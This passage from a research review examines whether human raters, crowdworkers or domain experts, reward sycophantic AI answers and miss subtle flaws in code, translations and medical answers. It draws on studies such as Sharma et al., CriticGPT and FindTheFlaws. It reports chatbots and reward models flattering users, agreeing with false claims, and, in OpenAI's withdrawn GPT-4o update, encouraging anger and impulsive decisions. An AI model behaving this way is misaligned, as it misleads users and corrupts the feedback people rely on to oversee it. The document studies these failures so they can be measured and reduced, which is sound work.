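The crowdworkers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. Sharma and colleagues plot the crowdworkers' rates for eight levels of difficulty, but their text gives percentages only for the reward model for Claude 2, an Anthropic model released in 2023. That reward model scored the sycophantic answer above a brief, unexplained correction, such as "I don't think that's right," 95% of the time. It usually scored a full explanation of the truth above the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time. Anthropic had trained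 the reward model on a mixture of human and AI judgments, so neither percentage measures how often people preferred the sycophantic answer.

The ban on checking limits what we can learn from the crowdworkers' choices. A worker with a search engine could find out in a minute that the harmonic series, the subject of another claim on the list, doesn't converge. The test therefore probably overstates how often workers with web access would accept a well-known misconception. The ban is reasonable for the subjects Sharma and colleagues wanted to imitate, in which raters lack expertise and can't make up for it. In GPQA, for example, web access helped skilled non-experts very little.

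The crowdworkers also hadn't stated the misconception themselves, so they had little personal reason to enjoy a response that agreed with it. The test therefore mainly measures the effects of ignorance and persuasion. The effect of difficulty fits this reading, because a rater who simply liked agreement would choose it about as often for an easy misconception as for a hard one.

The difficulty scale is rough, however. Sharma and colleagues ranked the claims by the probability Claude 2 assigned to each being true, which was below 1% for 76% of them. Since the eight levels are about equal in size, nearly all the claims in the first six are below 1%. Some claims at the hardest level are also debatable. For example, a dietitian might have good reason to defend an answer agreeing that vegan diets can prevent chronic disease. The researchers acknowledge that some of the claims they treated as misconceptions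 may be true.

Even a partial preference for sycophancy can have a large effect when a developer uses it to select answers. Sharma and colleagues asked a model for 4,096 sycophantic answers to each misconception, but a few of the answers corrected the user. For the hardest misconceptions, the answer that Claude 2's reward model ranked highest was sycophantic about 75% of the time. Always choosing a truthful answer when one existed would have reduced this to about 25%.

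### Agreement in three preference datasets

Sharma and colleagues also looked for sycophancy in HH-RLHF, the public dataset from Bai and colleagues' work with crowdworkers at Anthropic. GPT-4 compared 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, better written or closer to the user's views. A regression much like the earlier rater model then estimated how each feature affected the crowdworkers' choices. Crowdworkers favored truthful answers, but matching the user's views was also consistently among the most predictive features. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points.

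A preference for agreement is harmless when the user is right, so Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) separated valid claims from invalid ones in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They studied HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. In Chatbot Arena, members of the public ask two models their own questions and vote for the better answer. In Community Alignment, raters in five countries choose among four answers to prompts meant to bring out differences in values.

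An AI grader, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, scored each answer from 0 (strong challenge) to 6 (explicit validation). Bhattacharjee and colleagues then counted how often the preferred answer was more agreeable than the rejected one, and how often it was less so. The margin is the difference between the two. The last column of the table leaves out pairs with equal scores.

| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Margin | More agreeable, without ties |
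|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | 52% |

When one answer was more agreeable than the other, crowdworkers and Arena users preferred it equally often. Community Alignment's margin is small partly because it has many ties, but its raters also had a weaker preference for the more agreeable answer in the remaining pairs.

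Much of the preference was for agreement that was warranted. When the grader looked only for inappropriate agreement, preferred answers contained it slightly more often than rejected ones in HH-RLHF (by 2.3 points) and Chatbot Arena (by 2.0), while the difference in Community Alignment was only 0.1 points. Preferred answers were also less likely to challenge a user who was right, by 2.5 points in HH-RLHF, 4.1 in Chatbot Arena and 0.7 in Community Alignment.

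The datasets differ most on moral and interpersonal claims that the grader considered invalid. One example is a tenant's plan to punish a negligent landlord by posting bad reviews from several accounts.

| Type of claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
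| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The raters' role is a more plausible cause of this pattern than ignorance. Judging the tenant's plan takes no professional knowledge, and Arena's users are unlikely to know much less about ordinary morality than other raters. But an Arena voter who describes a quarrel may be choosing between an answer that takes their side and one that criticises them. HH-RLHF's crowdworkers were in a weaker form of the same position, because they were instructed to choose as if they had written the request. Community Alignment's raters took part in a project about differing values, which may have encouraged them to think about what a good answer should do.

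How open a user is to criticism also seems to matter. When Arena users made an invalid claim but invited criticism, they tended to prefer the less agreeable answer (a margin of −3.5). Arena's voters are the users themselves, so this suggests that people who ask for criticism reward it at least some of the time. For the same kind of exchange, the margin was +6.7 in HH-RLHF and +4.1 in Community Alignment. Arena therefore had the lowest margin here, although it had by far the highest for invalid moral claims.

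### Why the datasets are not a clean test of rater pools

The three groups of raters judged different answers, which also came from different models. About 92% of the HH-RLHF examples contained a factual claim, compared with 59% in Community Alignment. Moral claims were more than twice as common in Community Alignment as in HH-RLHF. Arena had the most users who seemed closed to criticism. An answer that agreed with the user may also have won because it was more complete or because the alternative was a clumsy refusal, and the margins don't adjust for either.

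The AI grader adds more uncertainty. It agreed with the majority of three of the paper's authors on 275 of 299 answers. In all 24 disagreements, the grader marked the answer as inappropriately agreeing with the user and the majority did not. Two other AI graders gave overall margins in the same direction, but the three graders agreed only modestly on which answer in a pair was more agreeable, with kappas between 0.29 and 0.41. The comparison of moral claims depends on the grader even more, because it also labeled which claims were invalid.

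Community Alignment's U.S. raters favored answers that agreed with invalid factual claims, by a margin of +10.1. This estimate is imprecise because its 375 pairs come from only about 125 choices, each among four answers. Still, it is a reason not to assume that Community Alignment's raters are generally better at rejecting sycophancy. They may have judged moral claims thoughtfully and still missed factual mistakes.

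None of the three datasets was designed to use domain experts, so the margins don't directly measure the effect of expertise. They suggest that a developer could change how raters treat answers that agree with the user by changing whose question the raters judge and the instructions they receive.

### How people respond to being agreed with

Experiments with live chatbots show the second reason more clearly, since the participants themselves receive the agreement. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people each talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the 33% expected if they had no preference. Those who chose it were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than other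 participants to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

Someone who chooses a sympathetic answer is close to knowing that it agrees with them and not minding. Enjoying a sympathetic conversation isn't a mistake, but the choice becomes a problem when a developer records it as a judgment that the sympathetic answer was better advice.

Agreement can also make a chatbot seem more competent. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people who had used a sycophantic model rated their trust in its performance 6% to 8% higher than people who had used a non-sycophantic one. They were also 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions. Such people may take agreement as a sign that the advice is sound, rather than accept worse advice because it feels good. Expertise could reduce this error by giving them another way to judge the advice.

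Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, measured approval and accuracy for the same chatbots. They tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini that differed in their instructions. The "objective" version was told to put accuracy above agreement while remaining respectful, two others were told to be mildly or strongly sycophantic, and the fourth had no special instructions. All four scored between 53% and 54% on neutral knowledge questions. They were then tested on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, while a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer.

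| Version | Correct after pressure | Respect | Satisfaction | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | 3.66 | 3.76 | 3.73 |
| No special instructions | 59.6% | | 4.41 | 4.26 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | | | |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | 4.47 | | |

The ratings, on a scale of one to five, came from a separate experiment. Naveed and Fain randomly assigned each of 200 people from Prolific to one version for discussions of content moderation, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. The table shows the average ratings given in the paper. After statistical adjustment, the objective version scored 0.71 to 0.81 points lower on respect than the other three, and 0.47 to 0.64 points lower on satisfaction. It scored about half a point lower on trust than the version with no special instructions.

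Neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher with participants than the ordinary one. The ordinary version already agreed with users' stated opinions 72% to 80% of the time on three benchmarks where 50% would be neutral. The gap in approval therefore seems to come more from participants penalizing disagreement than from rewarding praise.

Naveed and Fain do not conclude that people knowingly prefer errors. The discussions were about opinions, so participants couldn't see that the objective version was better at holding on to correct answers. The objective version's instructions also changed its tone, not only how often it disagreed, and a warmer version that disagreed just as often might have scored well. In another experiment, 198 people revised emails with a chatbot's help, and the quality of the final emails didn't differ detectably between the more agreeable version and the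 objective one, though two short emails leave little room for large differences.

Laypeople can recognise sycophancy when asked about it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) showed Prolific participants conversations between a chatbot and another person. Across two samples of just under 300 people each, participants gave higher scores for uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement to chatbots instructed to flatter and agree. They tended to like the excited chatbots and dislike the obsequious ones. Their impressions of uncritical agreement were mixed.

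Noticing flattery in someone else's conversation takes no technical knowledge, so experts may be little better at it than crowdworkers. Experts' knowledge helps them judge whether the chatbot was right to agree with the user. For example, a crowdworker can see that a chatbot accepted everything a user said about a drug interaction, but may not know whether the user was right.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

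In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used ChatGPT model. Users approved of the update, but reviewers were doubtful. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished the rollout on 25 April and began to withdraw the update three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains how the update passed review.

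The update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before release, the company's standard evaluations looked good and a small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, but some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called that the wrong decision.

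These experts were experienced model designers at OpenAI who knew its rules for how models should behave. They had no special qualification in the subjects that users asked about. Their advantage probably came from their role and the time they spent with each model. A user who presses thumbs-up is responding to one pleasant answer, while a tester who holds many conversations can notice that the model praises everything. If the MFA readers were tired of AI-sounding prose, that would be a similar effect of repeated exposure.

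The episode is weak evidence that experts detect sycophancy reliably. The testers hadn't explicitly flagged it, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI wrote its account after the failure was public, when a vague doubt would look more meaningful, and didn't report how often testers felt similar unease about updates that turned out well. Still, users who were asked whether they liked the model gave different answers from designers who were asked whether it behaved as intended, and only the designers' question left room to object that the model was too pleasant.

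### What professionals notice

Therapists have reason to distinguish support from agreement. In *Evaluating an LLM-Powered Chatbot for Cognitive Restructuring* (2025), all the mental health professionals who reviewed a therapy chatbot praised its ability to validate users' feelings. Several also warned about effusive praise and "toxic positivity", an insistence on optimism that can make distressed people feel dismissed. The study had no lay group, and people without training might have raised the same objection.

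*Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (2026) describes a study in urban India in which participants saw conversations with two medical chatbots, Verity and Max. Verity refused to prescribe medication, which made it seem less useful to some participants, while Max gave the kind of concrete help they expected from a doctor. 54% of participants preferred Max in at least two of three comparisons. Participants with more education tended to prefer Verity and those with less tended to prefer Max, a difference of 0.78 standard deviations.

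Education is different from medical expertise, and it is correlated with income and past experience of doctors. Several participants said that a consultation without a prescription had little value. They may not have known that the prescription was inappropriate, or they may have wanted it anyway. The comparison can't separate these reasons.

### The experiment that would settle it

No published experiment appears to have given the same sycophantic and correcting answers to domain experts and crowdworkers. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) comes closest. It compares how laypeople, clinically trained raters and AI judges assessed replies to people seeking emotional support, which a language model wrote in its default style, as a friend or as a therapist. The comparison can show what each group notices, but the raters scored individual replies, and the replies differed in persona rather than in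 whether they agreed with a mistaken user.

A direct test could keep the two answers the same and change only the user's message. In one version, the user asks whether the central limit theorem requires 30 observations. In the other, the user insists that it does. Both answers would have to read naturally after either message. A rater who doesn't know the truth should choose the wrong answer about equally often in both versions, while one who likes agreement should choose it more often when the user believes it. The pull of agreement is then

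pull = P(chooses wrong answer | user believes it) − P(chooses wrong answer | user only asks)

Comparing the pull in the two rater pools would show whether expertise changes the preference for agreement. Comparing how often each pool chooses the wrong answer when the user asks without stating a belief would show how much expertise reduces ignorance. The user's stated belief could also persuade raters who have no view, so the researchers should ask raters which claims were true after they finish all their comparisons. The researchers could then calculate the pull separately for raters who knew the truth, had no view or shared the user's mistake.

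Each pool would need equal time and the same access to a search engine, or differences in working conditions could be mistaken for differences in knowledge. Warm and blunt versions of both answers would separate the effect of agreement from that of tone, which Naveed and Fain couldn't do. The set should also include messages from users who are right, in case experts correct people out of habit. The study could test the effect of role by randomly assigning some raters to choose as if they had written the message and others to choose what was best for the person who wrote it.

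Several experts should judge each pair. In an early test for the *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025), which proposes a safety evaluation for mental health chatbots, 15 licensed clinicians gave the same conversation different ratings 57% of the time. The researchers would also need to use sources independent of the judges to establish which claims were false. Otherwise, a mistake shared by the whole profession would count as correct.

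The basic comparison shows two versions of the message to each of two rater pools, making four cells. If the judgments were independent, detecting a ten-point difference between the pools in their pull toward agreement with 80% power would take about 800 judgments per cell. The experts would make 1,600 of these judgments, which would take about 130 hours at five minutes each. The study would need more judgments if raters judged the same pairs repeatedly or if it also tested tone and instructions. If experts chose fewer wrong answers overall but showed the same pull as crowdworkers, expertise would have reduced ignorance but not the preference for agreement. If the instructions changed the pull equally in both pools, a developer could reduce sycophantic labels by rewriting the instructions, without paying for experts.

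## Subtle flaws in code, reasoning and long answers

A subtle flaw is an error that a reader can find only by checking steps, sources or code. Every sentence in a program, proof or legal memo may sound reasonable even though one step is wrong. A rater who doubts that a sample needs 30 observations can look it up, but no reference book lists the mistake in a particular answer, so even an expert with enough time needs a way to test that answer.

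### Two functions with the same output

Someone asks a chatbot for a Python function that makes a list of n empty lists. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, use this example to show how a person can plant a bug in working code. The correct answer uses `[[] for _ in range(n)]`, which creates n separate lists. The flawed answer uses `[[]] * n`, which creates one list and refers to it n times, so a change to any of the lists appears in all of them. If a program makes three lists and adds "x" to the first, the correct answer gives `[['x'], [], []]` and the flawed one gives `[['x'], ['x'], ['x']]`.

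When one of two short functions has a subtle flaw, a crowdworker who doesn't program will probably pick the one with the friendlier explanation. A search engine is little help, because nothing in the flawed function looks odd enough to search for.

A trained contractor who knows some Python may run both functions. Both print `[[], [], []]`, so the contractor concludes that they do the same thing and prefers the shorter one. The test is sensible, but it misses the flaw because the contractor doesn't change one of the lists. Running it may also make the contractor more confident in the wrong label.

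An experienced Python programmer may recognise the mistake at once, having made it before, but could still miss it in the middle of a 300-line program if their attention has lapsed by then. A statistician who works in another programming language might do no better than the contractor.

### How time limits a check

Suppose an answer has n steps, one of which is wrong, and nothing indicates which one. Checking a step takes t minutes, the rater has T minutes in total, and d is the chance of recognising the flaw when checking the right step. As long as there isn't time to check everything,

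P(finds the flaw) = d × T / (n × t)

If a solution has 30 steps and each takes a minute to check, a rater with ten minutes can check a third of them. Suppose d is 0.2 for a non-specialist and 0.9 for a specialist (both values are invented). The non-specialist then finds the flaw 7% of the time and the specialist 30% of the time. With half an hour, the specialist finds it 90% of the time. In practice, specialists also read faster and know which steps tend to go wrong, so their advantage under time pressure is probably larger than in this example.

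Longer answers also give raters more chances to see errors that aren't there. If each sound step has a 2% chance of looking wrong, a rater who checks all 30 steps of a correct solution will object to at least one of them 45% of the time. That matters in a comparison. Let h be the chance that a rater finds fault with the flawed answer and f the chance that the rater finds fault with the sound one. If these are independent, and the rater picks the answer without a fault and otherwise guesses, then

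P(correct label) = ½ + (h − f) / 2

If half the answers are flawed, a suspicious rater who faults 90% of the flawed answers and 45% of the sound ones gets 72.5% of labels right. A more cautious rater who faults 60% of the flawed answers and 5% of the sound ones gets 77.5% right. Counting only the flawed answers each rater catches would favour the suspicious one.

### Translators and crowdworkers

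Researchers in machine translation faced this problem before chatbots were common. A translation can read smoothly and still misstate the original, so a rater has to compare the two texts sentence by sentence. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) reassessed translations from the 2020 round of WMT, a yearly translation competition. For each of two language pairs, English to German and Chinese to English, the study used ten translations of the same news articles. People wrote two or three of the translations in each set.

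Crowdworkers and professional translators scored the same passages from 0 to 6, and both groups could see the rest of the article. A separate group of professionals marked the errors in each passage, up to five, and labelled each error's type and severity. A major error usually counted for five points and a minor error for one, so lower totals are better. The table gives average scores and ranks for five of the 20 translations.

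| Translation | Crowdworkers' score | Professionals' score | Professionals' error points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese–English, human A | 5.09 (2nd) | 4.34 (1st) | 3.43 (1st) |
| Chinese–English, human B | 5.03 (7th) | 4.29 (2nd) | 3.62 (2nd) |
| Chinese–English, machine (THUNLP) | 5.11 (1st) | 3.98 (7th) | 5.34 (7th) |
| English–German, human paraphrase | 5.04 (5th) | 4.32 (3rd) | 1.41 (3rd) |
| English–German, machine (Tohoku) | 5.11 (3rd) | 3.95 (4th) | 2.02 (4th) |

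The crowdworkers' ranks make their preferences look stronger than they were. In Chinese–English, their scores for second and seventh place differed by only 0.06 points, so they mostly failed to tell the translations apart. In English–German, the crowdworkers' scores for the best and worst translations differed by 0.46 points, while the professionals' scores differed by 1.84.

The crowdworkers and one group of professionals used the same scale, so the change in ranking must come mainly from who the raters were. The professionals also gave three ratings per passage where the crowdworkers gave one, which reduced noise. Switching from scores to marked errors hardly changed the professionals' ranking, but it made the gap between human and machine translations clearer and left a record that others can check.

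Linguists had produced the human paraphrase by rewording an existing German translation as freely as they could. Freitag and colleagues think crowdworkers prefer literal translations because they are easier to compare with the original, which would make literalness a surface cue. But the competition's own English–German raters, a mix of researchers and translators, also ranked the paraphrase last of ten. The abstract of *Experts, Errors, and Context* calls the competition's raters crowdworkers, which was true only for Chinese–English. The official English–German ratings were sparse, with fewer than one for every two passages, so chance may partly explain the paraphrase's last place.

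The professionals differed in which errors they marked. *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) reports pairwise agreement of about 0.58 for English–German and 0.41 for Chinese–English, higher than with simple scores. The strictest Chinese–English translator gave 79% more error points than the most lenient. This had little effect on the ranking because each translator marked all ten versions of an article, so a strict one penalised them all. The machine translations date from 2020, so the size of their disadvantage is weak evidence about current systems.

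### Programmers looking for known bugs

McAleese and colleagues, then at OpenAI, tested people from the company's usual pool of contractors for ChatGPT, who reported a median of five years' experience with Python. One contractor planted a bug in code written by ChatGPT and described what was wrong. The contractor was supposed to keep the bug only if an AI critic missed it at least once in three attempts. A different contractor later reviewed the code. Reviewers could run it and consult manuals, and they took a median of about 50 minutes.

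ChatGPT and CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to write critiques, both caught substantially more of the planted bugs than the contractors did. McAleese and colleagues read the contractors' reviews and attributed the gap mainly to contractors making fewer comments. They also found that contractors sometimes lacked knowledge the task required, such as knowledge of a particular Python library, and that some of the bugs were hard to find.

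A specialist in the relevant library would have the missing knowledge, but might still stop looking after finding one or two problems. Stopping early does less harm in a preference label than in a code review, because one serious bug can be enough to reject an answer. It becomes a problem when both answers have bugs and the rater finds only the less serious bug.

The planted bugs were harder to find and more severe than a second set, which raters had caught during ordinary work on ChatGPT. The second set excludes bugs that nobody noticed. Neither set can therefore show what share of bugs raters miss in everyday labelling. CriticGPT had trained on planted bugs like those in the test. Ordinary ChatGPT had not, but it still did better than the contractors, even though the contractors had chosen bugs that an AI critic sometimes missed.

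To test CriticGPT on something closer to everyday labelling, OpenAI used ChatGPT training answers that a rater had called flawless, most of which had nothing to do with code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, contractors reviewed the answer again with its critique. In 24% of these cases, they said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor reviewed "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% received a similarly low rating. The 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had criticised, so it isn't the share of all flawless ratings that were wrong. Some contractors may also have lowered their ratings because a critique sounded confident, and OpenAI had no independent record of which answers were flawed.

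### Critiques that catch more and invent more

CriticGPT's critiques contained many more trivial complaints and invented bugs than the contractors' own. When contractors edited CriticGPT's critiques, the resulting reviews were more comprehensive than those they wrote alone and contained fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's. Contractors often deleted comments or left them unchanged, and less often added new ones. On code with naturally occurring bugs, other contractors preferred the edited critiques to unaided human reviews 60% of the time, and preferred CriticGPT's unedited critiques to them 63% of the time.

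The contractors who compared critiques saw a description of the known bug. Without one, they often disagreed about which critique was better. Knowing the bug makes it easy to judge whether a critique mentions it, but raters making ordinary preference labels don't get such a description.

Another OpenAI experiment was much closer to preference labelling. Contractors saw two solutions to a competition programming problem, one that passed the tests and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to pick the working one. They couldn't run any code, which would have been the most direct way to find the answer. Critiques from an early model did not help them significantly, and their accuracy fell as the problems got harder. The researchers had drawn many solutions from the model to find suitable pairs, and the critic couldn't spot the bugs that remained in the failing ones, so its success with planted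 bugs didn't carry over to this task.

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) write in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that CriticGPT was built for simpler tasks and wasn't suitable for everyday use. OpenAI's later reviewer can search a whole codebase and run programs, which helped it catch more critical bugs with fewer false alarms. Human raters need the same access, because even an experienced programmer who sees only a new function can't tell that it breaks code in another file.

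The same team decides whether a comment is worth showing by estimating

value = P(correct) × saving − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a comment takes five minutes to check and a false alarm wastes ten more. If missing a real bug would waste an hour later, showing the comment saves time on average when it has more than a 21% chance of being correct. If missing the bug would waste only ten minutes, the chance must be above 75%. Inside OpenAI, programmers changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. Some of the other comments may have been correct too, since a programmer can agree with a comment but decide that it doesn't matter.

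Fifty minutes per answer is far more than most labelling projects allow. Some contractors in Ouyang and colleagues' study ranked nine answers at a time, which would take seven and a half hours at that pace. Even at half an hour per answer, one expert judgment on each of MultiPref's 10,461 pairs would take over 10,000 hours. Many of those answers don't need such careful checking, but raters can't always tell in advance which ones do.

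### Half an hour with a wrong answer

In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave experts a good deal of time and still found many of the experts' judgments doubtful. They collected long solutions in several fields and had experts mark the errors. For the medical part, they picked 319 multiple-choice exam questions that were hard for GPT-4. According to the exam's answer key, GPT-4 had answered 255 of them wrongly, each time with a long explanation. One clinician reviewed all 319 questions, and nine others split the same set between them. The clinicians could search the web but couldn't see the key, and they reported spending a median of 29 minutes on each question.

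Individual clinicians' answers matched the key between 51% and 59% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The clinician who reviewed every question agreed with GPT-4 on about 201 of them. Since GPT-4 matched the key on 64, this clinician must have given the same wrong answer as GPT-4 at least 137 times, or on 54% of the questions that GPT-4 got wrong. For the other nine clinicians together, the figure was at least 42%.

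GPT-4's explanations may have misled the clinicians, but a person and a model can also make the same mistake independently on a difficult question. From question 150 onward, the researchers warned the clinicians that the model did badly on these questions. The first clinician then agreed with GPT-4 less often (58%, down from 69%) and with the answer key more often (58%, up from 46%). The other nine hardly changed. The warning helped one clinician at most, and the later questions may just have been easier for that clinician.

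In another part of *FindTheFlaws*, a surgical resident and a general practitioner independently reviewed 2,383 sentences from arguments about surgical cases. Both found fault with 598 sentences, and only one of them found fault with another 479. They therefore agreed on 56% of the 1,077 sentences that at least one of them faulted. If both faulted the same number of sentences, kappa is about 0.56. Some of the disagreement could reflect their different training, but one expert's list of errors would still have been quite different from another's.

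Programmers did much better when they had to support their verdicts with test cases. Two programmers judged each of 650 short competition programs, half of which contained a bug that GPT-4 had planted and then failed to find. They had to supply one test case that the program failed if they called it wrong, or four that it passed if they called it correct. The two programmers agreed with each other and with the known result on all but 32 programs.

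This contrasts sharply with the result for OpenAI's contractors, though the tasks aren't directly comparable. The programmers only had to decide whether a short competition program met a precise specification, while OpenAI's contractors had to find a particular bug in an answer to an open-ended request. Still, requiring a failing test case gives a rater a reason to keep looking and makes an invented bug hard to report. This only works where a program can check whether the answer is correct, which excludes most legal and medical advice.

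The programmers also read an explanation arguing for the correct verdict on each program, and they found problems in 323 of the 648 explanations. An answer can therefore reach the right conclusion through bad reasoning, which a rater who checks only the conclusion will miss. A rater can also wrongly reject a correct answer because of a minor slip in its explanation.

### When the answer key is in doubt

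On 97 of the 319 medical questions, neither clinician chose the answer in the key. Recchia and colleagues set these questions aside as unreliable. Both clinicians may have been wrong, the key may have been wrong, or the correct answer may differ between the UK, where most of the clinicians had trained, and the US, where the exam comes from.

Recchia and colleagues found fewer problems in GPQA's most carefully checked subset. Twenty scientists, 17 of whom had a PhD in a relevant field, reviewed its 198 questions. The team set aside seven because the reviewers disagreed with the question writers. For several of the seven, one of GPQA's original checkers had already expressed doubt.

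Some disputes have no correct answer. In a set of 48 grammar questions about Lojban, a constructed language, one expert objected that 18 had no correct option because both sentences offered broke a certain rule. Another expert replied that Lojban speakers disagree about whether breaking that rule makes a sentence ungrammatical.

These are test questions, not preference labels. Also, 97 out of 319 is not an error rate for medical exams, because choosing questions that a model gets wrong makes questions with a wrong key overrepresented. Suppose 3% of an exam's keys are wrong, and the model's answers differ from 90% of the wrong keys and 20% of the correct ones. Then about 12% of the questions it appears to get wrong have a wrong key, about four times the share in the whole exam.

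A faulty answer key makes good raters look worse than they are. If 10% of the answers in the key are wrong, a rater who always knows the truth scores 90%, while a crowdworker who picks a common misconception gets credit whenever the question's author shared it. A study that uses such a key will underestimate how much expertise helps. Using deliberately planted errors avoids some of this problem, if the original answer was sound.

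### Scientists reading about their own papers

Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026), in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, asked ten scientists and engineers to judge answers about papers they had written. The participants had 10 to 45 years of research experience and came through contacts at NASA's Langley Research Center. Each wrote 12 questions about three of their own papers, and Mixtral, a small open model, answered them using passages from the papers.

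In a two-hour session, each expert first read the answers and talked through whatever seemed wrong. They then went through the answers again with a list of questions based on error types the researchers had found in earlier work. The table shows how many of the ten experts reported each type of error.

| Error type | Unaided | With the list |
|---|---|---|
| Misunderstands the paper | 10 | 0 |
| Right idea, wrong details | 8 | 2 |
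| Misses the main point | 8 | 1 |
| Missing references | 2 | 3 |
| Invented page, section, table or figure numbers | 1 | 2 |
| Invented citation details | 1 | 8 |

Without help, the experts were good at noticing errors of meaning. When one asked how diffractive optics are made, the model described what they do and where people use them. The expert said almost all of it was true, but it didn't answer the question. A layperson might have been satisfied with it. Experts could also tell when a summary left out the most important result, which is hard for readers who don't know the paper.

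Only one expert noticed invented citation details unaided, because the model had got that expert's own name wrong. With the list, eight experts reported them according to the published table, although the text names only five. Checking an author's name or a page number doesn't require a science degree, so a crowdworker with a copy of the paper and clear instructions could probably do it. That would leave the scientist more time to look for errors of meaning.

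The list may not account for all of the improvement. Everyone used it on a second reading, when they had more time and were already familiar with the answers. A comparison group that read the answers twice without a list would show how much the extra reading helped. The table also counts experts rather than errors, so someone who found one false page number counts the same as someone who found 20. With ten participants and no laypeople, the study can't measure how much expertise helped.

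In an earlier stage of the project, two scientists and a non-expert, one of the system's developers, separately labelled problems in 68 answers. They named 49 kinds of problem. All three people identified 20 of these, while 15 appeared only in the scientists' notes and 14 only in the developer's. For one answer about testing a set of microphones, the developer wrote that details were missing. The scientist who knew the project identified the missing test and noted that most of the lessons had come from it.

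### Errors that a rubric doesn't mention

The scientists listed general types of error. A rubric for a medical question can be more specific, but its writers have to decide what matters before they see the answer. *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether rubric scores fall when an answer contains a known error. OpenAI's o3 answered questions from HealthBench and HealthBench Professional, where clinicians wrote the rubrics, and from LiveMedBench, where a model generated them. Without using the rubric, another model added one of 13 types of error to a copy of each answer and left the rest of the copy unchanged. An AI grader then scored both versions.

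On all three benchmarks, the most common result was a tie. Farrow and colleagues give the example of a dose that is a hundred times too high and leaves the score unchanged. They summarise the results as

P(original scores higher) + ½ × P(tie)

which is 0.5 for a rubric that can't tell the versions apart and 1 for one that always prefers the original. HealthBench reached 0.599, so the original scored higher only 20 percentage points more often than the version with the error. HealthBench Professional was close to 0.5. It has about two criteria per question, compared with 11 in HealthBench, and therefore fewer chances to mention the altered fact.

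On HealthBench, the original won most of its comparisons for only three of the 13 error types. Rubrics often covered errors a clinician could anticipate, such as telling someone with an urgent problem to wait or recommending a treatment that contradicts the evidence. They were much worse at detecting wrong doses and wrong thresholds, such as an incorrect blood pressure target. Rubric writers can't list every number an answer might contain or every unsupported diagnosis it might add.

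Some of the missed errors were important. Twelve reviewers, including five doctors and four medical students, examined 117 pairs, with two reviewers per pair. In 80% of their reviews, they said the planted error could change the diagnosis or the patient's care. The two reviewers agreed on 69% of pairs. Agreement was strong for errors in doses and thresholds, which were among those that rubrics detected worst.

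Replacing the AI grader with two others didn't change the main result, so a weak grader is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Criteria written for a particular question separated the two versions better than general ones (0.61 versus 0.54), but only when they mentioned the altered fact. The experiment doesn't show how many of these errors a physician would catch, because no physician scored the answers without knowing about the errors.

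Farrow and colleagues also added criteria for the error types they had planted. The grader then detected 91% of invented evidence and 62% of treatment errors, but the criteria had specified which types of error to look for. The grader also flagged real studies as invented, especially those published after its training data ended.

Web search worked better for some errors that are hard to anticipate. On 380 pairs that had tied, a program split each answer into claims and searched for evidence on each one. It flagged the planted error about 78% of the time, but it also flagged at least one claim in 55% of the original answers. Nobody had verified those answers, so some of these flags may have been false alarms and others real errors by o3.

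## Raters who see an AI's judgment first

A program that flags false claims helps a rater only if the rater can tell which flags to believe. The same problem arises whenever a labelling screen shows a model's judgment beside the answers. The model may propose a score, suggest a winner or write a critique, as CriticGPT did for OpenAI's contractors. The rater can then accept a wrong suggestion (over-reliance) or reject a right one (under-reliance). If the model's suggestions are right with probability q, then

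P(correct label) = q × (1 − u) + (1 − q) × (1 − o)

where u is the rater's error rate when the suggestion is right and o is the error rate when it is wrong. Someone who always follows the model has u = 0 and o = 1, and so is right exactly as often as the model. Expertise could lower o by giving a rater grounds to object. It could also raise u, if experts trust themselves more than they should.

Nearly all the evidence on these two errors comes from grading and medical diagnosis, so it applies to preference labels only indirectly.

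### Tutors and Prolific workers

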